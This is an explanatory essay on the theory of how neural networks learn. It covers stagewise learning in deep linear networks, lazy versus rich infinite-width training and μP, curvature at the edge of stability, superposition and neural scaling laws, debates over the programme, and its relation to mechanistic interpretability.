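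The model also shows how learning would change under different conditions. If the patterns were equally strong, the network would learn them together. If u₀ were a millionth instead of a thousandth, the half-learning times would be 2.49T and 6.91T, so the pause between the stages would be longer. If the network had only one layer of weights, the rate would be (s − u)/T, and the network would half learn both patterns after about 0.69T. The stages therefore result from multiplying weights in successive layers, starting with small weights, and having patterns of unequal strength.

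Saxe and colleagues also showed that the equation for u does not depend on which hidden neurons carry a pattern's signal (there are usually many), provided that different patterns use independent combinations of neurons. This independence is an idealisation, as are the equal starting weights and the uncorrelated inputs. They checked the independence and equal-weights assumptions by simulating linear networks that started from small random weights, and the formula was a good approximation.

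### From linear to non-linear networks

Real networks aren't linear, so Saxe and colleagues tested whether a non-linear network follows similar learning curves. They trained it on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, which they generated from a branching tree, like a family tree of species. The network learned the stronger patterns first, and its curves roughly matched the formula. The researchers warned that the match probably depended on the problem.

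Later research gives some reasons to expect stages in non-linear networks too. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) starts from the fact that two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates. They therefore stay identical, and the network behaves as if it had one fewer neuron. A large network can thus behave like the best small one, and learning pauses at that point. The point is called a saddle because, like a mountain pass, it is level but still has a way down. The network eventually leaves the saddle, begins to use one more neuron, and approaches the next saddle.

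Depending on the network's design, a unit may be a neuron, an attention head or one of the small filters that image-recognition networks slide across a picture. Zhang and colleagues proved that the level places exist for a broad class of networks, but they analysed the movement between them only for certain two-layer networks, and partly by informal argument. These two-layer networks can produce similar curves even though they learn in stages for different reasons. In the linear ones, the stages arise because some patterns in the data are stronger than others. In the others, where the output depends on the square of some weights, the stages arise from chance differences between the units' starting weights.

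The strongest result for deep non-linear networks concerns only the first pause. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long this pause lasts when some layers start with weights of a small size ε. Its length grows in proportion to ln(1/ε) if two layers start with small weights, 1/ε if three do, and 1/ε² if four do. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the pause about twice as long with two such layers, ten times as long with three and a hundred times as long with four.

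They proved that changing the number of neurons per layer, adding layers that start at normal size, or choosing among many smooth neuron functions can change this wait only by a constant factor. A good idealised-model explanation needs this kind of demonstration. They also tested the theory on new cases. It leaves one constant unknown, so they measured the wait at a single value of ε and predicted the waits at other values. For networks trained on real images, they set the constant using handwritten digits and correctly predicted the waits for small photographs of animals and vehicles.

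But Rawal and DeWeese chose the small starting weights themselves, and their theory requires at least some linear correlation between the inputs and the right answer. There is no such correlation when the task is to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, because neither input alone predicts the answer. The networks also had a single output, in which case the theory predicts that all the patterns begin to grow together. The linear model implies the same, because with one output there is only one pattern to find. Rawal and DeWeese's result therefore explains the length of a pause better than it explains a series of stages.

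Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied deep networks built from ReLU neurons, a common type that passes on only positive totals. They proved that along the fastest way out of the first saddle, one pattern is stronger than the others in the later layers. In the sixteenth layer, for instance, that pattern is at least twice as strong as any other. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody had yet shown that such networks go from saddle to saddle throughout training.

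Language models also tend to learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI must study training, cites evidence that these models learn early to predict the next word from the previous word alone. But it warns that networks may instead be learning frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns may happen to be frequent in nature or in the data people collect. The deep linear network can't settle whether simplicity or frequency explains the order, because a pattern's strength in that model already includes how often it occurs.

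### Infinitely wide networks

Another way to simplify a network is to imagine that each layer has infinitely many neurons, so that one can describe the neurons as a population rather than individually. Physicists similarly treat a gas as having infinitely many molecules. Whether the network's hidden layers learn anything depends on how one shrinks each neuron's contribution as the number of neurons grows.

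Suppose a layer has N neurons whose weights are all about 1 in size, and training has to change the output by 1. The first theories of training at infinite width divided each neuron's contribution by √N. If every neuron changes by 1/√N in the right direction, the output changes by N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1. With 10,000 neurons, each has to change by only about 1%, and the required change shrinks to zero as N goes to infinity. Researchers call this lazy learning.

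Lazy learning makes the mathematics much easier because the weights move so little that the network's output depends almost linearly on them, just as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. Theorists can then calculate what the network will learn and how well it will do on new examples. These predictions are accurate for lazy networks. But since the neurons hardly change, they can't learn to detect edges, faces or anything else they didn't detect at the start. The theory therefore leaves out the learned features that interpretability researchers study, and it often overestimates how much data a real network needs.

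If one divides by N instead, each neuron has to change by about 1 to change the output by the same amount, because N × (1/N) × 1 is 1. The neurons then learn new features, even at infinite width. Researchers call this rich learning. Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons moved and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the error still fell but the neurons barely moved. The same network can therefore be lazy or rich depending on the multiplier, so having many neurons isn't what makes it lazy.

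There are two infinite-width limits, so the large width of real networks does not by itself make infinity a harmless idealisation. Imbue (2026), a company where Simon works, says that the approximation means more now that networks have widths of 10,000, but that width is close to infinity in both limits. To choose between them, one has to know that real networks change their features.

This choice has helped companies set the learning rate (the size of each training step) for their largest models, on which they can't afford to try many values. The theory of rich learning led to a set of scaling rules called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, under which the best learning rate should stay about the same as a network gets wider. This prediction was new, and it came from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. In experiments with transformers, the best rate fell as width increased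 under the usual rules but hardly changed under μP. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and use the same setting for a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory doesn't fully explain why the rules already work so well at the widths people use.

Many theorists go further and suspect that all practical networks roughly approximate infinite ones, as a weather forecast on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They say a general benefit of finite size would refute it, if that benefit were something other than saving money, data or time and one couldn't get it in any other way. For now, much of the field relies on the hypothesis as an assumption.

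### Why the ground gets steeper

Theorists also start from regularities in real networks and look for a simple model that explains them. One such regularity concerns how sharply the error curves upwards around the network's current weights. If the curvature is c and the learning rate is η, a simple valley-shaped error has a slope of cx at a distance x from the bottom. Each training step therefore changes x to:

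(1 − ηc) x

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature c of 15, each step overshoots the bottom but ends up half as far from it as it started. With a curvature of 25, each step ends up one and a half times as far away, so the distance keeps growing. The steps become unstable when c exceeds 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

When researchers train typical networks on all the data at every step, the curvature rises to about the limit of 2/η and hovers there, without training failing. Simon and colleagues describe a good explanation of the hovering: in a real network the valley isn't perfectly regular, and the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter ground. Calculations based on this idea closely match the paths real networks take. But nobody has an equally good explanation of why the curvature rises, except in simplified cases such as deep linear networks.

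### More features than neurons

Idealised models can also be about what a network represents, which brings them closer to mechanistic interpretability. Many researchers think networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart. But the overlap causes errors, because whenever one feature is active, the values read for the other two are each −0.5.

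With more neurons, the directions can overlap less. In a network with m neurons, a unit vector has m components whose squares add up to 1, so the average square is 1/m. The squared overlap between two random directions also averages 1/m. If these overlaps cause most of a network's error, doubling its width should halve the error.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this idea by adapting a toy model from Anthropic. The model compresses a long list of features, some much more common than others, into a few numbers and then reconstructs the list. With a training setting that discourages superposition, it represented the most common features and ignored the rest. How much extra width reduced the error then depended on how common the ignored features were. For example, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.5, doubling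 the width should remove only about 29% of the error. With a setting that encourages superposition, doubling the width roughly halved the error for many different distributions of frequencies.

When superposition is strong in the toy model, the frequency of the features has little effect on how the error falls with width. Liu and colleagues couldn't solve the model exactly, so they found this by varying the frequencies. They also found an exception. If a few features are far more common than the others, the error falls faster than the width grows.

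They then studied four families of open language models, with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and measured the overlaps between the directions that the models use to output tokens. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the error that depends on width was proportional to 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore removed about 47% of this part, compared with the 50% predicted by the toy model.

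The match is close for a model with no attention and no grammar, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Random directions would also have squared overlaps of 1/m, so finding such overlaps in a language model doesn't show that they cause its errors. A rival toy model predicts the same exponent for a different reason. In that model, many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, and averaging more of them reduces the error. This mechanism mainly applies to networks with spare capacity.

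Liu and colleagues also left out the layers that process a sentence. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and the researchers argue that the error from these layers probably shrinks at a similar rate. This omitted detail matters most, and they assumed rather than showed that it was irrelevant. A better test would be to train language models with the same width but different amounts of superposition and see whether their errors differ as predicted.

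### Why error falls as a power of size or data

The fall in error with width is one case of a neural scaling law. As a network gets more weights, data or computing power, the reducible part of its error falls as a power of the amount. If the exponent is 0.25, sixteen times as much data halves that part of the error. AI companies use these laws to plan their largest training runs, yet Simon and colleagues write that nobody knows why error follows a power law or what determines the exponent.

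In one theory, a smooth error curve is the sum of many small stages. *Position* (2025), which urges theorists to solve simple layered models first, describes a version in which a network has to learn many separate skills. Each skill behaves like a pattern in a deep linear network, so the network learns the common ones first. If the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, many small drops in error can add up to a power law as well. Researchers fitted the model's constants to the first skill alone, and the model then matched how a non-linear network learned the later ones. But they had designed the task and built its list of skills into the model, and nobody has such a list for English.

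Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, avoid this problem by measuring the text itself. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as one sees more of the preceding text.

These two quantities could determine an exponent in the following way. Distant tokens are only weakly correlated, so it takes a lot of data to distinguish the correlation from chance. As an invented example, suppose the correlation is inversely proportional to distance. Random error in measuring it is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so sixteen times the data lets a network use a context four times as long. If the remaining uncertainty about the next token is inversely proportional to the square root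 of the context length, sixteen times the data halves that uncertainty, which gives an exponent of 0.25.

Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the exponents for two collections of text, simple children's stories and text from Wikipedia. Their predictions used no adjustable constants and closely matched the results of training two kinds of language model from scratch. Predicting results this way is a much harder test than fitting a curve to known results. The match also gives some evidence that the differences between the two kinds of model don't matter, although both are transformers. The theory covers only cases where data is the limiting factor, so it doesn't compete directly with the superposition theory, which is about width.

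### Critics and defenders

The most detailed criticism of the programme is the blog post *Quick Paper Review*. It argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained known facts and has had little practical use. It makes an exception for scaling rules such as μP, but says people could have found these by experiment or with much simpler models. It also points out that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding the algorithm that a particular network has learned.

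The first complaint is less fair to the most recent work. Rawal and DeWeese predicted waiting times they had not yet used, and Cagnetta and colleagues predicted exponents without adjusting anything. But the complaint about usefulness still has force. Rawal and DeWeese's networks started from deliberately small weights, and the language models Cagnetta and colleagues studied learned from far simpler or smaller sets of text than commercial models do. A simple model of a linear network does give much of μP, but this seems an odd objection to a programme that recommends simple models.

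*thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the field, is more sympathetic, though the researcher admits that the programme flatters their own work. The post notes that physicists learn a great deal from systems as simple as a weight on a spring, and that the same mathematics recurs in more complicated ones. It also suggests that predicting a scaling exponent is a good test of a theory, because this single number depends on the data, the network's design and the training method. A theory that predicts it correctly has probably found the right way to think about all three. Simon and colleagues make a similar point but accept that no theory yet predicts exponents reliably across realistic settings.

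Some people think theorists are studying the wrong thing. One reader of *Quick Paper Review* commented that good mathematics has explained little about the best language models, which suggests that the important complexity is in the data. There is some evidence for this. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different designs that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. This is hard to explain unless the data largely determined what they learned. The reviewer replied that the learner must matter too, since a rock doesn't generalise from any amount of data. Both points seem right, and the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues needs facts about text as well as assumptions about how networks use it.

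Similarities between networks can also mislead. Researchers have reported that large networks trained in different ways learn similar representations, and Simon and colleagues count this as evidence for universality. But they note that the result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Even if networks do converge, the convergence would still need explaining. Physicists have derived which differences between fluids don't matter to their shared behaviour, but nobody has done this for real networks.

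### What each approach can do for the other

Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability will help each other. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features are directions, that each feature is active only occasionally, and that complicated mechanisms consist of simpler ones. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. It could also explain how mechanisms arise, much as evolution explains why animals have the organs they do. In return, interpretability researchers find phenomena for the theory to explain in networks trained on realistic data.

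For example, interpretability researchers discovered the waves in the network that adds on a circle, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) then offered a theory of why they appear. The theory describes a two-layer network whose neurons take turns becoming active, and predicts that the network will learn the waves in its inputs step by step. In one test, the network added numbers modulo 20, and the inputs contained three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. As with the birds, the unequal strengths set the order in which the network learns.

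This helps to explain why networks of this kind use waves, but not why the network that Nanda and colleagues studied used its particular five. Their inputs gave each number its own separate signal, and such inputs contain every wave equally. The five waves therefore presumably depended on the random starting weights, and Nanda and colleagues had to look inside the network to find out which waves it used.

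The same is true of the birds. The deep linear network explains why a network whose training stops after 2T confuses canaries with robins, and why almost any network with small starting weights would do the same. But suppose a fully trained image-recognition network labels one photograph of a robin as a canary. It may have relied on the yellow leaves in the background, or a neuron for beaks may have failed to respond. The equation for u can't distinguish these possibilities, because it is the same whichever neurons carry the signal. That is why it applies to so many networks, but someone who wants to correct the mistake would have to trace the features and connections that produced it.
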